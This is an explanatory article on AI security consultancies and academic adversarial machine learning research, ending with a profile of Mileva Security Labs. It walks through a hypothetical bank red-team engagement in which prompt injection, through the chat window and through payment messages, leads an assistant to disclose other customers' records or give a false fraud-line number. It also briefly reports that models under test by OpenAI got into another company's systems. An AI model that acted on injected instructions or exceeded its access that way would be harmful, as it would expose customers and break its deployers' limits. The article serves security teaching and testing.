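# AI security consultancies and how their work differs from academic research

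## What AI security consultancies do

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data and tools they connect to, from people who attack or manipulate them. An AI security consultancy is a firm that clients pay to assess or reduce the risk of such attacks, whether or not it also sells a product. Some clients are companies and government bodies that use AI in their own services. Others are AI developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta that train large models. Consultancies work in engagements, which are contracts with an agreed scope, a time limit and a deliverable, usually a report.

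AI security consultancies do two kinds of work. The first is helping clients protect their own systems. For example, a hospital that uses a model in its booking service might want to know whether an outsider could make it leak patient records. The second is testing whether a model could harm other people, for instance by helping someone break into a company's network. The client for this work is usually an AI developer. The testers set up an evaluation environment (the computers, networks and simulated targets used in the test) and measure how far the model gets.

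Both jobs, securing AI systems and checking whether models help attackers, involve red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its attacker within agreed limits. One firm can do both. *Security for the AI you are racing to ship*, a service page from the cloud security firm ControlPlane, offers assessments to businesses that are launching AI features. It also describes how the firm helped OpenAI red-team GPT-4o, Operator, o3-mini and Deep Research. The findings went into the system cards, the documents in which a developer reports the tests run on a model at its release. The draft Cyber AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate but overlapping areas. The distinction matters because a client can learn little about one from a good result in the other. For example, a model that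 refuses every request for help with a break-in can still disclose a customer's records if the company using it has set it up badly.

### The main risks

Much of the vocabulary comes from adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives each class of attack a name and a number. A client needs to know about six risks, the last of which has little to do with machine learning.

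An attacker can manipulate an input so that the model misreads it. The standard example is a stop sign altered slightly so that a car's vision system takes it for a speed limit sign. An attacker can also poison the data from which a model learns. If a spam filter learns from users' reports, a spammer can teach it to let spam through by filing enough false ones. Model theft doesn't require a break-in, because a competitor can send the model thousands of questions and train a copy on the answers. Data leakage exposes private information from the training data or from records the model can access, as when a shop's chatbot gives one customer another customer's address.

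Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction. The attacker may type the text directly into the chat. In the indirect form, the model encounters the text in a document, web page or message while doing another task. For example, a CV might contain a line addressed to the AI assistant that summarises it for a recruiter, and the assistant then ranks the applicant first. OWASP (2026), an open community of security practitioners, ranks prompt injection first in its list of risks to applications built on language models.

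There are also ordinary software flaws around the model, such as an unpatched server, a password left in public code or a database that anyone can query without logging in. Vassilev and colleagues note that the damage from an attack can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. ControlPlane tells clients that its testers examine the hosting platform, login credentials and data routes before they test the model itself. That order suits a firm that has spent a decade securing cloud platforms, and it is sensible because an attacker who can get into the database directly has no reason to manipulate the model.

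### One engagement, from scoping to retest

A hypothetical bank with customers in Britain and Ireland has built a customer assistant on a language model that it rents from an AI developer. When a logged-in customer asks what they spent on trains in March, the assistant requests the account records from an internal lookup service and uses them to write an answer. It cannot move money. The bank wants to launch the assistant in two months and hires a consultancy to attack it first.

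The two sides first agree on the scope of the test. The testers may attack the assistant, the lookup service and the connection between them, but not the payment systems or the bank's staff. They get a copy of the system with dummy customers, so that nobody touches a real account, and the phone number of an engineer who can stop the test if something breaks. The work will take twenty days. 2T Security's *Artificial Intelligence* listing on the British government's Digital Marketplace offers AI security advice from a small consultancy at £450 to £1,800 a day. At those rates, twenty days would cost between £9,000 and £36,000.

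Next the team writes a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. This one covers two attackers. The first is a fraudster who has opened a genuine account and wants to read other people's accounts. They can use the chat as often as they like but know nothing about the bank's internal design. The second has no login and can only put text where the assistant will read it, by sending a customer a small payment with a message attached. The bank asks the team to leave out foreign intelligence services, which is reasonable for a twenty-day project, but it means the report will not cover the risk from them.

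The system inventory lists every model, data store, tool and credential involved. ControlPlane puts this step before the threat model, though in practice each tends to change the other. At the bank, the inventory shows something missing from the scoping documents, that the lookup service runs on a single credential that can read every customer's account.

The testers then examine the lookup service as they would any other software, by reading its code and sending it requests it should refuse. They also attack the assistant through the chat window and through payment messages. A language model may answer the same input differently each time, so an attempt that fails nine times may work on the tenth. The testers therefore repeat their attempts and record an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a defined goal. Readers need to know the goal and the number of attempts to interpret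 the rate.

The team rates each finding by likelihood and severity. This is close to the definition of risk that Vassilev and colleagues adopt, which combines how far an event threatens a system with how bad the outcome would be. They decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. Similarly, a consultancy can rate a finding, but the bank has to decide how much risk to accept. Likelihood is harder to judge than severity. If an attacker can retry freely and attempts are independent, an attack that works 15 per cent of the time has about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty tries.

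The main finding might appear in the report like this:

| Finding 1 | The assistant discloses other customers' account records |
|---|---|
| Rating | Critical: likelihood high, severity high |
| What happened | Logged in as one dummy customer, testers persuaded the assistant to fetch and display the balance and recent payments of another |
| Evidence | 9 successes in 60 attempts; a success is any record belonging to someone else |
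| What the attacker needs | A customer login, the chat window and the victim's account number |
| Cause | The lookup service accepts any account number that the model sends, and never checks that the account belongs to the person logged in |
| Recommended fix | Have the lookup service take the customer's identity from the login session and refuse every other account; do not rely on instructions to the model |
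| Mapping | OWASP list: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency. Vassilev and colleagues: prompt injection (NISTAML.018), compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) |
| Owner and deadline | Account services team, before launch |

A second finding is that text in a payment message led the assistant to give the customer a false phone number for the bank's fraud line in 4 of 50 attempts. The team rates this finding medium because the attacker must reach a customer who then asks about that payment.

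The report has two sets of readers. ControlPlane promises engineers enough detail to reproduce each attack, and promises risk and compliance teams an evidence trail. At the bank, the engineers need the row on cause, while the compliance team will mostly read the rating, the mapping and the deadline.

The bank's engineers make the fixes, sometimes working alongside the consultants, and the testers return for a retest. They repeat the 60 original attempts on the first finding and add 60 new ones to check that the fix doesn't stop only the wording in the report. None succeeds, but with no successes in n attempts, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n (the usual 95 per cent bound), which here is 2.5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with a hundred tries would probably get through. The conclusive evidence is that the lookup service now refuses the wrong account number even when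 the testers send it directly, without the model, so the protection no longer depends on the assistant resisting manipulation.

The bank has shortened the payment messages and marked them as untrusted text, but the attack still works once in 50 attempts. The bank accepts the remaining risk, documents that decision, and launches. When the AI developer replaces the underlying model some months later, the chat results are out of date, which is why ControlPlane also sells reassessment.

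### What the firms sell, and which firms sell it

The bank bought testing, which produces findings about one system at one time. Clients also pay for advice, often by the day and often before there is anything to test. IOActive, an established security firm, offers consulting on strategy, risk assessment and remediation planning separately from fixed projects such as code reviews and penetration tests. In training, consultants teach the client's staff some of their skills. Products are software that keeps working after the consultants have left, such as a filter that inspects a model's inputs and outputs.

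Few firms keep strictly to one of these. 2T Security comes close, since it offers security design, architecture reviews and training, and has no product of its own. Its AI service also includes checking algorithms for bias and fairness, which is not protection from attackers, so buyers can't tell from the label alone what the service covers. ControlPlane runs platforms for capture-the-flag contests, in which people practise attacking a prepared system. AI security companies use these platforms to test their defences.

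Several kinds of firm sell AI security services. Established security firms, such as NCC Group (with its *Securing AI* offer), Trail of Bits and SRLabs, have added AI to their code review and penetration testing. Small specialist firms, such as Mileva Security Labs in Australia, started out in AI security. University spin-outs, such as Robust Intelligence and Gray Swan, build on their founders' academic research and tend to sell products. Contractors to AI developers, such as Irregular, test models before release. These categories overlap, as ControlPlane's work for OpenAI shows. A firm's service page is evidence of what it offers, but not of how well it does the work or how often clients order it.

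### The standards and laws behind the demand

ControlPlane promises findings "mapped to the frameworks that auditors are starting to ask about", and the bank's report includes a mapping row for the same reason. A board member or an auditor cannot judge a chat transcript, but can see that a finding belongs to a recognised class of risk and that somebody is responsible for it. Common labels also let a client compare this year's report with last year's, or one supplier's with another's. Clients also have a legal motive. KPMG's *NIST draft cybersecurity framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators may use the voluntary Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark of a company's diligence. KPMG has an interest in saying so because it sells advice in this area, but a company that has just had a breach would certainly prefer to have followed the guidance.

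The broadest of these documents is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is voluntary and covers far more than security. It sorts the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation, while the other three apply to particular systems. "Map" means working out a system's context and risks, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means acting on them. The bank's inventory and threat model fit under "map", its testing under "measure" and its fixes under "manage". NIST is now revising the framework.

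ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that applies to an organisation rather than to any one model. A company that adopts it must run a management system for AI, which means setting a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and impacts, auditing itself and correcting the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the company does this. A company cannot get the certificate through a penetration test alone, but the test provides evidence for the risk assessment.

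The OWASP list is much closer to what testers do. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, then sensitive information disclosure, then excessive agency, which means an AI system has more tools or permissions than its task requires. It then lists supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store documents for search), and improper output handling. OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of incidents. Security vendors sponsor the project, which could bias the ranking toward risks their products address, so the incident data are a useful check.

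Clients can easily miss the limits of mapping. A label gives the class of a finding but does not show how thoroughly anyone tested for it, so a report with nothing under "data poisoning" may only mean that poisoning was out of scope, as it was at the bank. The NIST taxonomy also does not give anyone a legal defence, as Vassilev and colleagues state explicitly. The labels also change. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy with a separate index of attacks on agents, which are AI systems that take actions by themselves. It is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

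The EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the duty most relevant to protecting a client's system. High-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must deal with poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article does not mention prompt injection by name.

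These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, delays them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. A consultancy that told a client today that the client's security "meets Article 15" would have no official standard to support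 the claim.

A separate legal requirement, already in force, creates demand for testing whether a model could help an attacker. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, and to conduct and document adversarial testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal shortcomings in both articles.

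Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the bank's assistant. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of high-risk use, and this assistant only reports balances and past payments. If the bank later lets it screen loan applications, Article 15 probably would apply, and the bank's compliance team will want the old findings already filed under the right headings.

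## What academic AI security research produces and how well it fits practice

A university researcher could not publish the bank's main finding. Academic reviewers would ask what it teaches about other systems, but software engineers have known for decades that a service must check who owns an account, and the fix protects only one bank.

### What counts as a contribution

Researchers in AI security publish mainly at conferences, where other specialists review each submission and recommend whether to accept it. These reviewers look for a new result that holds beyond one system. Some papers present an attack. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and the altered stop sign is a later version of the same idea. Other papers present a defence, which is a method that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Some contribute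 a measurement, such as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tests for comparing attacks or defences. Others contribute a proof, as in work on certified robustness, which tries to guarantee mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter a model's answer.

A consultancy's report doesn't need to contain anything new. The bank paid to learn whether its assistant was safe to launch, so a known weakness mattered to it as much as a new one. A researcher who spent the same twenty days confirming a known weakness in one product would have little to submit for publication.

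### More attacks than defences

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argued that the field rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them, and counted papers to support the argument. Zhang took the papers cited in 16 review articles, each covering some part of AI security, and sorted them by hand into "attack" and "defence" according to their main contribution. Zhang judged this from the paper's title and the review's description of it, and checked the abstract when those left doubt. The count excludes surveys, benchmarks and papers that did not focus mainly on either attack or defence.

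Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers after removing duplicates. The last column below gives the number of attack papers per defence paper.

| Where the paper appeared | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

Security venues account for 99 of the 126 extra attack papers. At USENIX Security, a leading security conference, the ratio of attack to defence papers is 3.5, while at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers. Computer vision is the exception among AI fields, with a ratio of 17 at one of its main conferences. Zhang takes these differences as a sign that each community has its own idea of a good paper. That is plausible, but a count of published papers can't separate what reviewers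 prefer from what researchers choose to submit.

The overall ratio also depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review, about how researchers evaluate a type of attack, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, about certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 lists together contain 1.40 attack papers for each defence paper. That figure would be 1.10 without the review of attack evaluation and 1.92 without the one on certified robustness. The direction of the imbalance is more reliable than its size, since 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers. Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys, and the ratio averaged 2.15 in the 15 where it could be calculated.

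Zhang acknowledges that reference lists show how review writers see the field, which may differ from what the field produces. The lists also lag behind the field. In the data, attack papers pull ahead around 2016, and the gap is widest in 2021. It seems to shrink after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time review writers need to catch up with recent work.

### Why attacks are easier to publish

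An attack paper needs to show only one success, whereas a defence has to work against many attacks and on many models without making the system much slower or less useful. Zhang gives an example from federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Some attacks reconstruct private data from the updates that the parties exchange. These attacks work best when each update comes from a single record, so testing them under that condition makes them look stronger than they generally are. Researchers proposing a defence have to deal with far more varied conditions.

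New results are also easier to produce in attack research than in defense research. Each new model is another target, and showing that a known technique works on it can be enough for a paper. After OpenAI released its GPT models, for instance, researchers published a wave of papers on membership inference, which means determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One of the reviews in Zhang's sample found that many of them had weak evaluations.

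An attack makes a clear story because it shows that people shouldn't have trusted a system. A defence paper reports that a method survived everything the researchers tried, but somebody may break it next year. Reviewers have grounds for caution, because published defences have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found this for most of the 12 defences it tested. An attack tends to keep its reputation even after someone fixes the weakness, since other researchers value what it shows about how models behave.

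Cost matters too, because a university laboratory can show with ordinary measuring equipment that a chip leaks information about the model running on it, but stopping the leak may require the manufacturer to redesign the chip. When companies do build defences, they often keep them private. Zhang cites a review that reports no known industry defences against several kinds of model theft, and points out that unpublished ones may exist. The fix at the bank would be missing from Zhang's count for the same reason.

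These explanations fit the numbers, but Zhang did not test them, and most come from remarks in the review articles. A direct test would compare how often conferences accept attack and defence submissions of similar quality, but the count includes only papers that somebody later cited.

### Whether the imbalance is a problem

Zhang considers the objection that a young field should study attacks first, because nobody can defend a system well before knowing how it fails, and early defences may give false comfort. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as later work on reconstructing data from federated learning did. Zhang replies that researchers have studied some attacks, including altered inputs and model theft, for years, and that the gap grew when it should have closed.

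The reply is convincing for those older topics but weaker for agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers about agents, 86 of them on threats. Five of those 86 covered attacks through messages between agents, and none covered attacks on the step in which an agent checks its own work. The mapping of attacks on agents is therefore unfinished. Zhang accepts that some subfields may still need mostly attack research while others have moved past it.

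The other objection is that the field already has plenty of defences but lacks people to implement them. A method that works in a paper may slow the product down, cost too much or require changes across a company's systems, and more papers wouldn't solve these problems. Zhang largely agrees, and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang argues that defences known only inside companies don't give the field shared knowledge of what works. The paper does not say which incentives would produce more public defence research.

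If the second objection is even partly right, consultancies have an obvious role. The bank paid mostly for getting a known fix into a working system, and universities give little credit for that work.

### Whether the attackers in papers are realistic

Another complaint about academic research concerns the attackers that researchers imagine. In July 2022, Georgetown and Stanford held a workshop on attacks against AI with people from industry, universities and government. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that researchers were still studying many attacks only in laboratory settings and that nobody had a full picture of the weaknesses in deployed systems. The participants recommended that researchers and security practitioners collaborate more closely.

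In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues tried to measure the mismatch between research and practice. They listed what each of the six most-studied attacks requires, such as the ability to change training data or to send the model inputs. The six were poisoning, altered inputs, model theft, membership inference, backdoors (tampering with a model so that it misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears) and attribute inference (working out facts about the training data from the model itself). Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered an anonymous questionnaire about who could access their data and models.

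Each of the six attacks was possible against some participants' systems. The most common arrangement, at 33 per cent, let outsiders send inputs to the model and see its outputs but gave them no other access. Another 25 per cent gave outsiders no access at all. Conditions for the most demanding attacks were rare, with only 4 per cent of participants letting outsiders both see inside the model and send it inputs, as many papers on altered inputs assume. About 35 per cent allowed altered-input attacks by someone who could not see inside the model.

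The mismatch is clearest for poisoning. Grosse and colleagues compared the share of training data that attackers alter in published papers with the share that participants collected from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. They took most of the figures for published papers from an earlier review.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers in which the attacker alters this share | Backdoor papers in which the attacker alters this share | Participants who collect this share from public sources |
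|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 30.3% |

Two of the figures are upper limits because the questionnaire's answer options did not match the ranges in the papers, and 20.7 per cent of participants skipped the question. Even so, the range that researchers studied most was the least common in practice. An attacker who wants to alter 10 per cent of the million messages a spam filter learns from has to get 100,000 doctored messages into the training data. A spammer might manage that against a filter that trusts every user's report, but would be unlikely to against one that learns mostly from the company's own archive.

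The table slightly overstates the problem, though, because an attack that needs 10 per cent of the data also works where half of it is public. Subtracting the bottom two rows and the missing answers leaves about 29 per cent of participants with at least a tenth of their data from public sources. An attack that needed only a tiny share could in principle work against about 49 per cent. However, these figures count all public data as alterable, when an attacker will rarely control every public source that a company uses.

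The questions about access to finished models gave a similar result. In 8 of 11 papers on altering inputs without seeing inside the model, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Fewer than 5 per cent of participants set a limit in that range. About 37 per cent allowed outsiders no attempts, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and another 16 per cent set no limit. Access was no tighter where the participant knew more about AI security, which suggests that access depends on business needs.

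The study is dated in one important respect. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it offers little evidence about companies that rent a language model, as the bank does. Most participants worked for firms based in Europe or North America. Participants could report only the access routes they knew about, so the real exposure may have been larger.

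### Why researchers assume a strong attacker

Grosse and colleagues asked for more research on attackers who can alter less than 10 per cent of the data or make fewer than 100 attempts. That would help consultancies, whose threat models often describe an attacker with little more than a login. But researchers have a good reason for starting with a stronger attacker. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how a system works, because a design is hard to keep secret for long. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a large computing budget. They want to know whether a defence works at all, and one that fails after a day of computing on rented machines only delays the attacker.

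Much of the argument over realistic threat models comes from treating attacks and defences alike, even though assuming a powerful attacker makes a result about a defence more convincing and a result about an attack less so. A defence that holds against someone who knows the design and has plenty of computing power should also hold against a fraudster who targets a bank with the same kind of attack and fewer resources. But if an attack works only for someone who controls a fifth of the training data, the bank learns almost nothing about the fraudster from it.

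Access can also change after a test. The bank might open its assistant to people without accounts, or an employee might leak its internal design. Grosse and colleagues themselves advise against relying on a limit on attempts when judging security, because a company can change the limit at any time. A twenty-day engagement covers current access, while research on stronger attackers gives some idea of what would happen if access grew.

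General results are also useful in practice because they can arrive before an attack has done damage. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate an application through the documents it retrieves. The consultants who put instructions into payment messages at the bank applied that idea to a new channel. They could include the attacker in their threat model without waiting for another bank to lose money.

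Open methods let outsiders check the work. Zhang published the list of sorted papers, so anyone who disagrees with how a paper was classified can reclassify it and recount. Reviewers of the research on membership inference could criticise weak evaluations because the papers described those evaluations. Hardly anyone outside the bank will read the consultancy's report, so if its testers made a similar mistake, probably nobody would find out.

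### What practitioners knew and feared

Early interviews suggest that many organisations knew little about the attacks researchers were studying. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft study, draws on interviews at 28 organisations. At each one, the researchers spoke to whoever built the machine learning systems and whoever was responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. Only 5 of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware, said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

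Many security analysts also assumed that the popular toolkits for building models were safe against such attacks because large companies had released them. Some organisations that rented their models expected the provider to handle the problem.

When asked which attack would hurt them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning, 6 chose model theft and only 2 chose altered inputs. None chose altered physical objects, such as the stop sign, which Kumar and colleagues suggest was because none of them made things like cars or drones. The sample leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as healthcare and banking and included no start-ups, so the typical company of 2020 may have been even less prepared.

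Later writers have repeatedly noted this difference in priorities. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises earlier studies as showing that most attack research concerns altered inputs, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and theft. It adds that universities teach future practitioners little about AI security, and that researchers tend to study a model alone, although companies run it as one part of a larger system. The bank's main finding depended on a connection that a study of the model alone would miss.

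A newer user study is too small to support firm conclusions. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. They found that people with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but found no such link for people with a background in machine learning. The two results differ little, since the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance was 3.5 per cent for work experience in security and 5.6 per cent for work experience in machine learning, just either side of the usual 5 per cent threshold. They also ran six such tests, and a standard correction for that would leave neither of the security results significant.

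The survey's descriptive answers are more useful. Five of the 12 participants had come across security weaknesses in machine learning projects they had worked on. Participants said they kept up with new threats mostly through social media, and also through blogs and online courses. One followed research papers from an academic conference on machine learning security. If these answers are at all typical, most research reaches practitioners second-hand, and consultants and trainers are among those who can pass it on.

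### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap in awareness has narrowed a good deal. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions. The interviews covered 17 organisations and ran from January 2025 to April 2026. The researchers' prepared list of five risks from using language models deliberately left out attacks such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but many participants brought these up anyway. One member of a red team had found a badly configured AI assistant that exposed the salaries of all employees.

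Some of this change comes from differences in who was interviewed. Thurner and colleagues interviewed only security staff who already used language models, whereas Kumar and colleagues also spoke to developers, at a time when few companies had a chatbot or similar tool connected to their records. Preparation has also improved more slowly than awareness. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues noted the lack of agreed procedures for responding to attacks on machine learning systems, and six years later one of Thurner and colleagues' participants was still asking for them.

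In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance highest of the five risks on the list. They feared that analysts would come to trust the model, stop checking its answers and miss a real intrusion. This can happen without anyone tampering with the model, so research on attacks doesn't cover it. A security team might reasonably want a consultant's help with over-reliance, but a paper on it would belong to a different field from a paper on poisoning.

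Industry surveys also suggest that companies are testing more, though the surveys come from companies that sell security testing. According to IT Brief New Zealand, two-thirds of respondents to a HackerOne survey said they formally tested at least 61 per cent of their AI systems. That is much higher than the 3 in 25 of 2020, even allowing for the different question and for how little "formally tested" may mean. Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Survey 2026* (2026) found that half of security chiefs named a lack of in-house expertise as a main obstacle, and three-quarters were using their existing security tools to protect AI. The sample was 300 senior security leaders in the United States, according to The Hacker News (2026).

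Answers also depend on who is surveyed. The SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, surveyed 536 practitioners and found that governance had fallen behind the use of AI. It also surveyed 57 senior executives. According to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, half of the executives said their organisation had a formal programme for AI risk, but only 36 per cent of practitioners said the same. The two groups may work for different organisations. If they don't, some of these programmes exist mainly on paper, which a survey of executives alone would not reveal.

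Research has moved towards practice as well. The best example is indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and colleagues demonstrated. About three years later, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cited Microsoft's security response team as calling it one of the most common techniques in real incidents. Some researchers now check their assumptions with the people concerned. *SoK: The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research* (2024) reports a survey of 106 healthcare professionals on how realistic the field's imagined attacks were.

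The attackers in papers about agents also have much less access than those Grosse and colleagues criticised. Shahriar and colleagues found that, of 77 threat papers that stated the attacker's access, 52 per cent let the attacker only send queries and another 27 per cent required no access to the model. They warn that this is partly a matter of convenience, because an attacker who only types into a chat window is easier to study. The figures concern a newer type of system, so they don't show that research on poisoning or model theft has become more realistic.

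Published results have become very hard to compare. Shahriar and colleagues counted 124 benchmarks and datasets in the papers on threats to agents, and 93 appeared in only one paper. Most papers give an attack success rate, but they define success differently. In one benchmark, attackers diverted the agent from its task in up to 86 per cent of cases but achieved their full goal in only 17 per cent. The higher figure is correct, but a consultant who quoted it to a client would give a misleading idea of the risk.

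Only 19 of the 66 papers whose main result was a success rate or similar score also reported how well the system performed its normal task under the same attack. Some researchers test agents with simulated tools, which can hide problems. One group that ran real tools found 32 kinds of failure, compared with 16 in simulation. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that a practitioner cannot rank two defences against prompt injection from the published numbers and would have to run both.

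## How Mileva Security Labs advises government, trains staff and estimates incident risk

Mileva Security Labs is a small Australian firm that sells advice and training on AI security. Harriet Farlow founded it in 2023, when few of the organisations she hoped to advise had heard of the attacks academics were studying.

Farlow had studied physics, worked on defence data projects at Deloitte and run technology workshops for a start-up in New York. She returned home because of the pandemic and joined the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, where she became acting technical director in the AI Hub. She also began a doctorate in AI security at UNSW Canberra and was still completing it when she started the company. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, she recalls that national security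 agencies took AI security very seriously in 2022, while most private organisations she met at conferences didn't know the field existed.

She wanted Mileva to raise awareness, which she admits was a poor basis for a business. She was asking companies to care about something new to them, and "the only evidence for this was classified". Much of the firm's later work looks like an attempt to work around that problem, first by asking the government to require AI security and then by collecting public evidence of attacks.

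### The case for treating AI security as cyber security

In 2023 the Australian government invited comments on a cyber security strategy that would run to 2030. In *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy*, Farlow and Julie Banfield, who was Mileva's chief technology officer, asked the government to treat AI security as an extension of cyber security. They reasoned that organisations were building AI into information systems that the country already had to protect, and that attackers exploit technical weaknesses in AI much as they do in other software. They concluded that cyber security practices such as testing, audit and technical controls matched to the risk should also apply to AI.

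They distinguished AI security from AI safety, which they took to mean harm from biased data or poor design. They would call it a safety problem if a recruitment model marked down women because of its training data, but a security problem if an applicant hid an instruction to the model in a CV, because the applicant is attacking the system on purpose.

The submission recommended public investment in technical work on AI security, including research, red teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and a way for academics to pass discoveries to the industries they affect. It also recommended policies and laws on how secure AI systems must be. Farlow and Banfield pointed out that Microsoft had led the way in designing software securely, but that organisations with less money needed regulation before they followed. Some large companies already had AI red teams, but nobody regulated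 what those teams did, so a team might exist mainly to reassure the public. Farlow and Banfield also suggested that the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Signals Directorate, could take on AI standards and incident reporting.

The proposal was practical because organisations already had security staff and budgets, and many weaknesses in AI systems have ordinary causes, as the bank's lookup service did. The evidence about the threat was weaker. The submission's examples, such as patterned glasses that make a facial recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, came from research papers, and it also suggested that faked transactions might crash the stock market. It claimed that over 90 per cent of surveyed businesses used AI but only a fraction considered its security, but the source was Kumar and colleagues' interviews at 28 organisations, far too few to describe business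 in general. Both recommendations would also have created work for Mileva.

Farlow and Banfield's submission asked for both guidance and legislation, and government agencies have published some of the guidance. In July 2026, according to GovTech Review, the Signals Directorate urged care in using AI agents for cyber defence, after models that OpenAI was testing got into another company's systems. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* likewise treats third-party models and datasets as a threat to an organisation's cyber security. Nothing in either publication suggests that the submission influenced it.

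### The Bureau of Statistics contract

In 2025 Mileva won a contract with the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which runs the census and publishes the country's inflation and employment figures. UNSW BusinessThink describes the work as an AI security policy and mandatory training, while HerCanberra's *How this Canberra female-led firm beat big consulting* describes a framework and guidance on risk assessment, produced with a partner company, Malware Security. In Pandagle's interview *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios* (2026), Farlow mentions a framework and a mandatory training programme. These are probably parts of one package, with a policy that sets the rules, guidance for staff on how to assess a new system, and training that covers both.

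Farlow calls the contract the first of its kind in the Australian government outside national security. But such work is hard to separate from general AI policy work. The Australian Tenders notice *Delivery of AI Policy, Strategy and Governance Policies* shows the Department of Home Affairs planning to engage another adviser, Black Mountain AI, for policies on the management, security and quality of its AI systems, from creation to retirement.

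The public record doesn't show what the Bureau paid. Federal agencies list contracts on the AusTender register, and the Australian Taxation Office tells suppliers that it publishes any contract above A$10,000 there within 42 days. However, AusTender's *Contract Notice View* says agencies name subcontractors only on request, so if Malware Security signed the contract and brought in Mileva, Mileva's name need not appear. Stoago's *What does MALWARE SECURITY PTY LTD do for the Australian Government?*, which compiles the register's data, lists four contracts between Malware Security and the Bureau, worth A$1.3 million together, but doesn't identify any of them as the AI work. Malware Security's A$65,000 contract with the Department of Finance for a vulnerability test of GovAI Chat gives a rough idea of prices in this market.

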